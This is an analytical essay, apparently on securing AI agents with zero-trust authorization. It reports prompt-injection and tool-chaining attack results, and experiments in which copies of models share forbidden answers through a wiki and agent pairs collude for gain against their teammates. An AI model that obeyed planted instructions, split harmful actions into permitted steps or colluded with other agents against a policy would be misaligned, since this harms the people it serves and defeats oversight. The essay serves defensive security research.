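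The attacker's skill makes a large difference. In the first 150 queries, the swarm never broke Gemini 4 Argon when it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it broke 13 of 100 scenarios when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. Attackers also benefit from experience. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a swarm that started with no known strategies left 35% of scenarios unbroken after 150 queries, compared with 5% for one that recorded what had worked in earlier scenarios. A company that tests its agents only once, against last year's attackers, will therefore underestimate how vulnerable they are.

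Results also depend on the setting and on how success is judged. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test but had a 78.6% chance of success with 200 attempts on a graphical screen. By September the order had reversed, with Fable 5.1 weak in coding but resisting all but 2 of 2,800 attempts on a graphical screen. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, reports that 19.6% of attacks compromised the agent when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when a simpler automatic rule was used.

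### Would a permission check have stopped these attacks?

The Gray Swan contest and the swarm test had no policy engine between the agent and its tools, so both measure how often a model follows instructions from the wrong person. Whether a good engine would have approved the resulting requests depends on what the attackers asked for.

In the swarm test, the attackers' goal was always unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and planted text gets the agent to record blood pressure readings in a health tracker. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose a harmless action because a model that knows about security might refuse a dangerous one even after mistaking whose instructions to follow. But because the goals were unrelated, an administrator could have blocked every attack in the test by giving the agent only the tools for the user's task. The results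 are strong evidence that models confuse the sources of their instructions, but weak evidence that limiting permissions to a task fails.

The Gray Swan contest is a harder test of permissions because its designers chose harmful actions close to the agent's real job. For example, an agent that sorts email marks a message about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Sorting email requires permission to mark messages as read, so the request would pass a check on identity and permission even if the administrator had carefully followed least privilege.

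### Signed delegation

One reply is to make each request carry proof of whose authority it uses. When the employee assigns a task, their device uses a private key to sign a record of the delegation. This record sets limits like those *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes. The agent attaches the record to each request and signs the request with its own key. The enforcement point checks both signatures and whether the request is within the record's limits. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it adds a second signed record, which may narrow the first record's limits but not widen them.

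If P is the set of actions the person may take, and M₁ and M₂ are the sets that the two records allow, the second agent may do only what is in all three:

allowed actions = P ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂

This proves that a particular person gave a particular agent a mandate, and that nobody changed it in transit. It also solves the problem at Tymshare, because the billing file was never in the user's P. An agent with broad rights of its own can no longer use them on behalf of someone who has fewer.

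But the signature covers the mandate, not the reason for a request. If the employee's record lets the agent use the calendar, the unwanted sales call is in P and in M₁, and the enforcement point will approve it with every signature in the chain valid. If the record had allowed the agent only to read the brochure, that limit would have stopped the call, and the signature would only have made the limit hard to forge.

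However, a legitimate step missing from the record fails until the person signs again. Hardy describes how programmers at Tymshare tried to foresee every case. Each clause that allowed more access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Letting a program switch between two authorities didn't scale well either, because some applications soon needed more than two. An agent whose steps nobody can list in advance would probably have the same problem sooner than a compiler.

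### Separating instructions from data

Another response is to stop agents from following any instructions in outside text. Developers can train a model to treat such text only as information, but training changes only how likely the model is to obey. The Gray Swan contest included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained this way. Dziemian and colleagues found that it and the other open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT models.

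A stricter approach divides the work between two models and uses ordinary software to enforce the separation. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, such as "read the brochure, summarize it, show the summary." A second model reads the brochure but can't call any tools. Software between them carries out the plan and tracks which values came from the brochure. Before a tool call, it checks whether policy lets values from that source go to the call's destination. Kurakin and colleagues cite CaMeL and FIDES as designs that apply this kind of systems security to agents.

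If the software is correct, the brochure can't add a step to the plan. This is a much stronger result than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is or how many times they try. With this design, we can tell whose wishes determined the action.

It can't show that the information is true. A brochure with a false price will still produce a false summary, and if the plan includes inviting the supplier's representative, the brochure can supply the wrong address. The policy may catch this if someone has written a rule requiring the employee to confirm any address from an outside document. The first model can also misunderstand its user, even without an attacker.

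This design limits agents most on tasks where outside text is supposed to determine the next step, such as following the installation guide in a code repository, handling a customer's emailed request, or fixing the problems listed in a report. A strict separation blocks such work or sends each new step back to the user. A looser one that lets the agent revise its plan after reading again allows planted instructions to influence that plan. An agent summarizing a brochure loses almost nothing under this design, while a coding agent may lose much of its usefulness, so a buyer would learn little from a single average figure for blocked work.

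### Authority that depends on current evidence

A third group of proposals makes an agent's authority depend on how trustworthy it currently is. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between trust and authorization. An organization typically sets an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but how much the agent should be trusted changes with what it reads. For example, an agent that reads a malicious email keeps the same permissions even though it should now be trusted much less.

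Shi and colleagues support this with a proof that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary program and attempts a forbidden deletion only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore also tell whether any program finishes, which is provably impossible. They conclude that permissions fixed in advance can't govern agents.

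The conclusion is too strong. An enforcement point doesn't have to predict an agent's behavior, because it can refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it. The difficulty arises only when the agent has permission to delete and might use it well or badly. The enforcement point then has to judge the purpose of the request, and a list of permissions doesn't help with that.

For those cases, Shi and colleagues propose multiplying the trust in what the agent has read by the trust in its plan, then dividing by the risk of the action. The system allows the action if the result is above an upper threshold, refuses it if the result is below a lower one, and asks a person if the result is in between.

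Suppose, for illustration, that booking a meeting has a risk of 0.3 and the thresholds are 1 and 1.5. Before the agent opens the brochure, both trust values are 0.9 and the ratio is 0.81 / 0.3 = 2.7, so it may book meetings without asking. An unfamiliar brochure reduces trust in what the agent has read to 0.4. The ratio falls to 0.36 / 0.3 = 1.2, and the system asks the employee, who can refuse the sales call. But it asks the same question when the employee wanted the call, which adds to the prompts that people already approve out of habit. The hard part is measuring the trust values, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do that.

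*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system that counts evidence only if it is both valid and applicable. An authentic, unexpired test report is valid, but it may not apply to an agent that has since received a new model or new tools. The system uses the qualifying evidence to set the agent's current authority, which can shrink and recover but never exceed a ceiling set by the person responsible.

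The system assigns a new number each time an agent's authority changes. In the paper's example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. The market then enters conditions in which nobody had tested the agent, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to number 42. When the order reaches the broker's gateway, the gateway rejects it because it carries the old number. A system that treated approval as final would have sent the order.

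This proves that an action was approved under the latest evidence the system had, but not that the evidence would reveal a hijacked agent. An agent that has just read a planted instruction still has the same model, tools and certificate as it did a minute earlier, and in the tests described above, the harmful request followed almost immediately. Unless something inspects the text or the request, the warning will come too late. The paper reports tests in one simulated trading system and does not claim to prevent harmful behavior in general.

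In Claude products, detectors that Anthropic calls probes look for planted instructions in material that reaches the model, and a separate classifier can block dangerous tool calls. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, the two together reduced the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. However, the attacks came from tests on an older model and were not adapted to these defenses.

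Safeguards can also interfere with each other. To limit misuse for hacking, Anthropic sends some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the trained coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair because the rerouted requests may have contained the stronger attacks, but rerouting requests to limit one danger appears to have increased exposure to another.

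Even an accurate check can block many legitimate requests, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests come from hijacked agents, and a check stops 80 of them but also 1% of legitimate requests. It then blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, or 125 for each attack it stops. To block only one legitimate request for each attack it stops, the check would have to wrongly block only about 1 in 12,500 legitimate requests.

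### When stronger checks stop helping

The strongest evidence against verification would be a steady rate of harmful requests that pass every check on identity, device and permission, and that stronger checks do not reduce. It is already likely that some harmful requests would pass every check, because the harmful actions in the Gray Swan contest were so close to the agents' real jobs. It is much less certain that stronger checks would fail to reduce the rate.

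For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the trained attacker's success rate in coding from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. Which figure matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is about 99% at the higher rate and about 50% at the lower one. The probes help an organization a lot if it notices the first failed attempts and removes the source, but hardly at all if it lets the attacker try 200 times. A patient attacker can also spread the attempts out. As Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarizes them.

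A direct test would run the same agents on the same ordinary tasks under ordinary zero trust, then with signed delegation added, then with instructions and data separated, and finally with authority that depends on current evidence. The organization would write down each task and its mandate beforehand. The attacker would have a stated budget and time to adapt to each defense, since an attack designed for one is a poor test of the next.

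Suppose ordinary zero trust approves harmful requests in 100 of 500 attack scenarios. If the full set of checks still approves them in 97, the difference could easily be chance, and the assumption that a system can verify an agent's requests would be in serious doubt. If the number falls to 10, the assumption still stands for systems that run the full set of checks, and the fault lies with organizations that check only identity, device and permission.

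The testers would have to count completed tasks as carefully as attacks. If the attack count falls to 10 because the agents now complete 200 of 500 ordinary tasks, down from 450, many companies will switch off the new checks, and their agents will be as exposed as before.

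## Can small permissions add up to a forbidden result?

An agent can reach a forbidden result without breaking a rule at any step if the policy engine checks each request separately and not their combined effect. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, attackers got agents to complete harmful chains of tool calls, but no policy engine checked those calls. Limiting an agent's permissions to its task blocks most unnecessary actions, but it is much less effective against a harmful combination of actions that the task needs.

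### Three permissions and a staff dinner

Suppose an agent is organizing a staff dinner. It is allowed to read staff files to find out what people can't eat, edit the dinner plan (a shared internal document), and email that document, but nothing else, to the restaurant. Company rules also require employees' medical information to stay inside the company.

The agent reads that a colleague has coeliac disease, writes this next to the colleague's name in the plan, and emails the plan to the restaurant, which now has a named employee's diagnosis. Nobody attacked the agent, and the policy engine applied its rules correctly to every request.

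An administrator who reviewed the permissions one at a time had a good reason to grant each. Reading the files seemed safe because the agent couldn't email them to anyone. Editing the plan seemed safe because it changed only an internal document, and sending the plan seemed safe because dinner plans contain nothing confidential. But each reason depended on a fact that another permission could change.

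Reviewing the permissions in pairs would not have helped, since any two of them are harmless without the third. The administrator would have to review triples, and their number grows quickly. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples:

| Permissions | Pairs | Triples | Time to review both, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 | About 5 hours |
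| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | About 178 hours |

Even these figures don't account for the order in which permissions are used. Order matters because sending the plan before reading the files discloses nothing, so a thorough reviewer of 40 permissions would have to consider 59,280 ordered triples.

If someone labels each permission with the data it reads and the places it writes to, a computer can do much of this work by searching for paths from confidential data to outsiders. The search would find the path from the staff files to the restaurant. It would also find many paths that the company wants to keep open, such as the one used to tell the restaurant that someone needs a gluten-free meal.

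Many real systems have simpler problems. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools a model can use but don't, by default, authorize each call. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent search one project folder without asking each time. The system stores this as permission to use the search tool, which can also search the user's private files. The agent can then send the results through an email tool the user has also approved, and a check on tool names can't distinguish this from normal work. These failures count against the deployment, because a control was missing or a permission was broader than anyone intended.

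### What three older results imply

Computer scientists studied combinations of permissions long before AI agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether anyone could check a whole permission system in advance. They described the system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. If certain rights are present, a command can add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

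Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every permission system, whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates an arbitrary computer program, using the table as its memory. The right enters a new cell exactly when the program finishes, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it finishes.

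A policy engine that judges each request separately can thus apply every test correctly and still let a right leak many commands later, and no general tool can warn the administrator every time. The result does not rule out checking a particular system. The proof relies on commands that can create new rows and columns without limit. If the numbers of users, objects and rights are fixed, the table has finitely many states and a computer can, in principle, search them all. In practice there may be far too many to search, since 10 identities, 20 resources and 3 rights already allow 2⁶⁰⁰ tables. These numbers aren't fixed on a platform where agents create files, tokens and further agents.

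The take–grant model is deliberately less flexible, which makes it easy to check whether small permissions can add up to a forbidden result. It represents the system as a graph whose arrows are labelled with rights. If Ann has a "take" arrow to Ben, she can get any right that Ben holds. If she has a "grant" arrow to him, she can give him any right that she holds. Participants can also create new points in the graph and give up their own rights.

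Lipton and Snyder's *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977) gives an algorithm that determines whether a right can spread, with a running time proportional to the size of the graph. If every point is an active participant, Ann can obtain a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects her to someone who holds it. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because cooperating participants can create a go-between and pass rights back through it.

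A policy engine built on such rules should check each permission when an administrator adds it. The engine can test the new permission's arrow against the whole graph in moments, without reviewing thousands of triples. Checking the arrow alone would miss connections that it completes. The answer is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone who could pass on a right will do so.

The basic model also tracks rights but not the movement of information. The restaurant never gains the right to read staff files, so the dinner would pass the check. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) adds rules under which information can pass from one participant to another if the first may write to a document that the second may read. With these rules, the check can find the path to the restaurant.

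*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) sets out access rules for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any bank's files but may not then open a competing bank's. The consultant may still open an oil company's files. A second rule limits writing, so that a consultant can't copy one client's secrets into another client's files for a colleague to read.

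Under this policy, the same request can be allowed on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday. An engine can't apply the policy if it judges each request on its own. It needs a reliable record of past access, which lets it apply the policy almost instantly. The policy is compatible with the NIST standard, which lets access depend on history. A contextual algorithm that only looks for unusual behavior would not be enough, because emailing a dinner plan is not unusual.

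A similar wall would have protected the diagnosis by forbidding outside email once the agent had read a medical note. It would also have blocked a harmless version of the plan. Brewer and Nash exempt sanitized information, but a person or another program must sanitize it first.

The record also has to follow the information an agent retains, not only its identity. If a restarted agent gets a new identity but keeps its conversation history, as on *Agyn*, a restriction tied to the old identity would not stop the new instance from sending out what the old one had read.

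### Experiments with chained tool calls

Experiments show how readily agents carry out the harmful combinations that the theory shows are possible. *STAC* (sequential tool attack chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) used language models to construct 483 test cases. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last was harmless by itself. Another ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired those that failed. A third wrote innocent-looking user messages that would lead to the earlier calls. An attacking model then had up to three turns to get the agent under test to make the last call.

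The attack succeeded in an average of 91.2% of cases across eight models. To measure the chain's contribution, Li and colleagues also made the final request alone in 390 of the cases. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for whole chains. Chaining made the attack more reliable, but the agents carried out most of the harmful requests without it.

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared chaining with direct persuasion, in which an attacker tries over several turns to talk the agent into the whole harmful task. They chose tasks that a monitor running on GPT-5.1 consistently refused.

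| Test | Comparison | Success without prepared chains | Success with chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, simulated tools | Final request alone | 72.8% | 95.1% |
| STAC, real tools | Attacker improvises | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| AgentLAB, Claude 4.5 | Direct persuasion | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| AgentLAB, Gemini 3 | Direct persuasion | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| AgentLAB, GPT-5.1 | Direct persuasion | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| AgentLAB, Qwen 3 | Direct persuasion | 78.1% | 96.3% |

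Jiang and colleagues attribute the large difference for Claude 4.5 to its safety training, which resists a harmful request made openly but not the same request split into harmless-looking calls. However, the comparison favors chaining because the attacker had up to 20 turns to build a chain and only 7 to persuade. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

The lower rates on real tools are probably closer to what an outsider could achieve. In the simulations, the attacker knew every tool and all the data in advance, but with real file and browser tools it saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. That comparison covered only 32 tasks with one model, GPT-4.1, so the gap between 12.5% and 35.5% is about seven tasks.

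Warnings in the agent's instructions didn't help for long. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call, the attackers' success rate on the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it rose to 86.7% after two more attempts. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks worked better, keeping the rate to 78.1% after three attempts. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a warning did 7 to 10 percentage points worse. They tried to argue their way around it, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. Continuing the conversation naturally would have worked better.

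These results are mainly evidence about whether models notice a harmful plan, and they reveal little about zero trust. The attacker gave orders through the user's own channel, as someone with a stolen account might, and no permission system checked the calls. STAC also put the damage in the last call by design, so a policy engine might have stopped many of the chains there, for instance by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. The dinner is harder for an engine because the company wants the agent to make even the last call.

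### Narrowing permissions as the agent works

An agent with fewer permissions has fewer ways to combine them. Cutting 40 permissions to the 5 that a task needs reduces the number of pairs from 780 to 10 and the number of triples from 9,880 to 10. Several systems now cut permissions automatically for each task or even each step.

*CreepScope* (2026) provides a way to measure how well such narrowing works. Let A be the permissions an agent can use at some step, P the smallest set it needs for that step, and F the smallest set it needs for that step and all later ones. Then

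excess now = A \ P, and excess with no remaining use = A \ F,

where the backslash means "without". If the dinner agent keeps all three permissions until the end, then when it sends the plan, reading and editing are in both excess sets, and a good system would already have withdrawn them.

But the forbidden result can occur even with perfect least privilege at every step. Suppose the agent can only read at the first step, only edit at the second and only send at the third, so it never has more permissions than it needs. The restaurant still receives the diagnosis, because withdrawing the permission to read doesn't remove what the agent has already read.

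Most of these systems work outside the model, with good reason. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. The systems differ mainly in how they work out what a task needs:

- **MiniScope.** Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the permissions that online services already define and work out which of them include others. An optimization program then selects the cheapest set that covers the agent's plan, given a cost for each permission, and the user approves it.
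- **Progent.** Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write rules about tools and their arguments, such as which person may receive a message. The model proposes new rules as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks whether a proposal would allow anything new. If not, the change takes effect automatically, and otherwise it needs approval.
- **AgenTRIM.** Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, first test an agent's tools to find out what they really do. By default, tools that only read count as low-risk and tools that change something count as high-risk. The agent generally keeps the low-risk tools and gets a high-risk one only for the step that needs it, after a language model has checked the call against a summary of the task's progress.
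- **PAuth.** Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, send the user's signed task to every service involved. Each service works out which calls the task implies, including the amounts and recipients. If the task is to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 and questions one of $101. Services sign the values they return, so the agent can't invent the balance.
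- **CapScope.** Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, set a limit for the whole task before the agent reads any files that an attacker might have altered. Each sub-agent then gets only its own share, so one that runs tests can't edit the program.

A task can have more than one "smallest set" of permissions. For example, one permission might let an agent read everyone's calendar, and another might let it read and edit only its user's. Either is enough to look up the user's next meeting, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. When it isn't, the choice depends on the weights someone has assigned to the permissions.

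Improvements were large in tests with planted instructions or calls outside the task. AgentDojo and ASB, both in the table, are benchmarks that test whether hidden text can divert an agent from its task.

| System and test | Harm without and with narrowing | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% of attacks succeeded | 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% and 3.9% of attacks succeeded | Agents completed about as many tasks as before |
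| PAuth, clearly worded tasks | PAuth stopped all 634 calls outside the task | None of 100 tasks needed extra approval |
| PAuth, original wording | PAuth stopped all 634 calls outside the task | 29 of 100 tasks needed extra approval |
| CapScope, program repairs | Harmful action ran in 47 and 3 of 75 runs | 68 repairs instead of 72, and 316 seconds on average instead of 145 |

Betser and colleagues also report that AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate of the defenses they compared on AgentDojo, and that agents completed more tasks with it than without any defense.

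Progent's figures come from a pessimistic setting in which the user approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the requests properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Shi, He and colleagues say that most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The 29 interruptions under PAuth happened because the tasks left out details, such as the time of a booking, or told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Asking the user was sensible, but people do word requests that way, so a company should expect closer to 29 interruptions than to none. Each service also has to analyze the task with a language model, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task. PAuth got its perfect score on calls that Sharma and colleagues constructed by changing amounts, recipients or tools. The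 harder tests of prompt injection include attackers who adapt to the defense, but this test did not.

CapScope had the clearest delays and false denials. In two of its seven failed repairs, the system had not granted permission to edit the file that contained the fault. In two others, the sub-agent that worked out the correct repair wasn't allowed to make it, and no other agent took over. In the remaining three, the program passed its tests, but the run had reached the 15-minute limit. Refusals caused some of the delay because agents repeatedly tried the harmful action in 27 runs, and each refusal led to more turns. Setting up the sub-agents and their permissions may also have added time, but Bouras and colleagues did not measure each cause separately. The tests used one inexpensive model on five small programs, so the delay could be quite different in larger projects.

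### Forbidden results without a violation

Clear evidence of failure would be a forbidden result that agents reach without violating policy at any step, and that keeps occurring after the organization has narrowed permissions to the task. The organization has to define the result as a state of affairs, such as "a diagnosis has reached someone outside the company," because if it forbids only particular calls, then by definition agents can't reach a forbidden result without breaking a rule. Investigators can then rerun the recorded calls through the policy engine to confirm that it should have allowed each one.

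The CapScope experiment comes close to this. One of its comparison systems wrote a policy for each task in advance and applied it to all the agents on that task. The harmful action still ran in 33 of 75 runs. The engine allowed it because some agent needed that kind of access for the repair, though usually not the agent that had read the planted text. When each agent had separate permissions, the number fell to 3. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining cases to permissions that were wider than the subtask needed, or that planted text had influenced. This is good evidence against sharing one policy among all the agents on a task and for the NIST standard, under which each requester gets only what it needs.

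It isn't evidence about chains of actions that a task requires. Bouras and colleagues state that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data, and that preventing this takes other controls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names "aggregation bounds", limits on what permitted actions may add up to, as one of two main unsolved problems.

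Some of these limits are easy to set. If an agent may pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, a running total would catch 20 payments of $490, which come to $9,800. It is harder to track what pieces of information reveal together. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes forbidding certain combinations of permissions as well as limiting permissions by role and task. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, propose combining the policies for individual tools into one policy for the whole chain. Either approach could stop the dinner plan from carrying the diagnosis, if someone had anticipated that combination. Both also need a record that covers every agent involved, because permissions held by different agents can combine too, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*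 (2026) points out.

A defender of zero trust has a simpler answer to the dinner example, which is that permissions for whole files were too wide. The agent needed to know that one guest required a gluten-free meal, but it didn't need the diagnosis. If the staff database had offered only meal requirements, ordinary least privilege would have been enough, so the example doesn't refute the standard.

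That answer doesn't work when an agent has to use confidential information to write to an outsider. An agent that negotiates with a supplier may need to know the highest price its company would pay, and its emails should reflect that limit without revealing it. Hiding the figure from the agent would make it a worse negotiator, and forbidding it to write to outsiders after reading the figure would end the negotiation. A company could test such agents by having outsiders try to work out the figure from the emails. Checking permissions is not enough for this kind of work if the outsiders succeed much more often than they could by guessing, even though every email followed the policy, and if every rule that prevents this also stops the agent from negotiating.

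## Can agents that each obey the policy defeat it together?

If one agent can write somewhere another can read, the two can together reach a result that the policy forbids and that neither could reach alone. Checking each agent separately can't reliably prevent this. In experiments from 2026, copies of some models cooperated even after the testers had forbidden it, while copies of others hardly ever did.

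### What two agents can reach

Suppose a finance agent may read 20 confidential files and write to the company wiki. A sales agent may read the wiki and 5 product brochures, and may email 30 customers. Neither has permission to send a confidential file to a customer.

We can measure reach here by counting flows, where one flow is a piece of information getting from one source to one destination:

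| Who acts | Possible flows | Flows from a confidential file to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent alone | 20 × 1 = 20 | 0 |
| Sales agent alone | (5 + 1) × 30 = 180 | 0 |
| Both, with the wiki | 20 + 180 + 20 × 30 = 800 | 600 |
| Both, without the wiki | 5 × 30 = 150 | 0 |

The larger of the two separate reaches is 180, and the combined reach is 800. The agents' separate flows account for 200 of the 800, and the other 600 are the ones the company wanted to prevent.

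Neither step violates the policy, so the policy engine allows both. The finance agent writes to an internal wiki. The sales agent reads a page it may read and emails an address it may write to. If the sales agent can also write to the wiki, the two agents can make requests of each other, but the leak only requires information to pass from the finance agent to the sales agent.

Wu and Gong (2026) prove in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* that a check limited to one department's information can't reliably catch such violations. In their example, a research agent logs a bug fix in a secret project called Titan, and a marketing agent mentions the fix in an email to customers. Marketing's records don't show that the name Titan is confidential. A check using only those records can't distinguish this email from a harmless one about an ordinary project, so it has to allow both or block both.

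*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes looking for these connections before the agents run, using a graph. An arrow goes from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second can read. Agents that can message each other directly get arrows both ways, because even a reply to a delegated task can influence the agent that assigned it. The security team sets a threshold so that only links between sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the company count. The graph shows what agents could do together, but not whether they have done it or would want to.

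### Confinement and separation of duty

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Ordinary access controls limit what the program can read, but they don't stop it from leaving data in storage that another program reads later.

Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. This works, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical". A looser rule lets the program call others if each of them is either trusted not to leak or also confined. The company wiki fails this rule because it passes on whatever an agent writes and is not confined. OpenAI's package server also failed it when agents used the server as a message board. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify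 every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Businesses have long handled a related problem by dividing sensitive work among several people. David Clark and David Wilson made this practice, called separation of duty, part of a formal security model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves the payment, so no single employee can pay for imaginary goods. The method assumes that employees will not easily conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random to make fraud harder to arrange in advance.

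The assumption is reasonable for people, because someone planning a fraud has to find a willing partner and risks being reported by everyone they ask. If 5% of employees would take part, the chance that two employees chosen at random would both be willing is only 0.25%.

Two copies of one model don't give the same protection, because they have the same training and may react to a situation in the same way. If the model would take part in 5% of situations and its copies always react alike, both would be willing 5% of the time, 20 times as often as if they decided independently. Choosing the copies at random doesn't help.

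### Cooperation that nobody requested

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested how readily copies of a model cooperate to break a rule. They gave groups of 2 to 128 copies a four-question quiz about US states. The answers were random numbers, so the copies couldn't know them from training, and each copy's private notes contained only two of the four answers. Every copy could read and write a shared wiki, but the prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's. It didn't mention that the other participants were copies of the same model. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could find another's note only by choosing the same page title.

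Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy answered a question correctly after reading the missing answer on another copy's page. Across five models, the average rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

Copies could meet without arranging it because they tended to think of the same titles. For groups of up to 16, the behavior of pairs predicted the rate of cooperation to within a median of 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models cooperated more than predicted. Copies of Gemma, for example, posted more answers after reading a page with many notes on it, and a separate experiment confirmed that the page was the cause. A company that tests its agents two at a time could therefore underestimate what a hundred of them will do.

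Among 14 models compared in groups of 16, the rule reduced cooperation in eight, made no difference in four and slightly increased it in two. More capable models did not cooperate more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, but without it they shared answers successfully in 55% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never cooperated, with or without the rule.

The 56% average comes from five fairly small open-weight models, so it is a poor estimate for the strongest agents in use today. Clark and Wilson's assumption seems to hold for some models and fail badly for others, so an organization would have to test the model it uses.

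Mixing models may make agents less likely to cooperate against the policy. Groups that combined Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B cooperated less than the average for single-model groups, weighted by the number of copies of each model, because the two models preferred different titles. A company could have one model request payments and a different one approve them. This is easy to do, but it may achieve little if the two agents can message each other directly and don't have to guess where to meet.

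*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of agents that gain at their teammates' expense. Teams divided up work such as software tickets or hospital transfers, and two agents on each team had a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than in a control group without the channel. When the experimenters told the pair to maximize its joint reward, this happened with 15 models.

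The unprompted result is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect, each model would have about an even chance of showing an improvement, so 11 or more of the 19 would improve about a third of the time, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. Agents also often planned to collude but then acted without colluding, so a monitor that reads only their messages can raise false alarms.

Agents can also break a policy together without intending to cooperate. Wu and Gong ran eight leading models in workflows like the Titan example, where each agent had only its own department's information, and found violation rates between 14% and 98%. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) cites research in which agents in economic simulations divided a market among themselves without instructions or direct communication, which closing a message board would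 not prevent.

### Spread that an attacker starts

In other experiments, the tester plants harmful material in one agent and measures how far it spreads. The agents that pass it on use their own valid permissions and haven't agreed to a plan.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and were connected only by the ordinary documents their users exchanged. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, one poisoned document spread an attack to 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service the attacker controlled, so strict limits on outbound traffic would have removed its main mechanism.

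Such an attack's growth depends on how many other agents each infected agent meets. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), coding agents worked in separate sandboxes but could exchange messages in pairs. In one example, the chance of infection at the third hop was about 16%. If the chance stayed there, an infected agent that met 10 others would infect 1.6 of them on average, and the number of new infections would grow about tenfold in five rounds. With 5 contacts, it would infect 0.8 on average, and the spread would die out. An organization can therefore stop an outbreak by limiting contacts, even if it can't make each agent immune.

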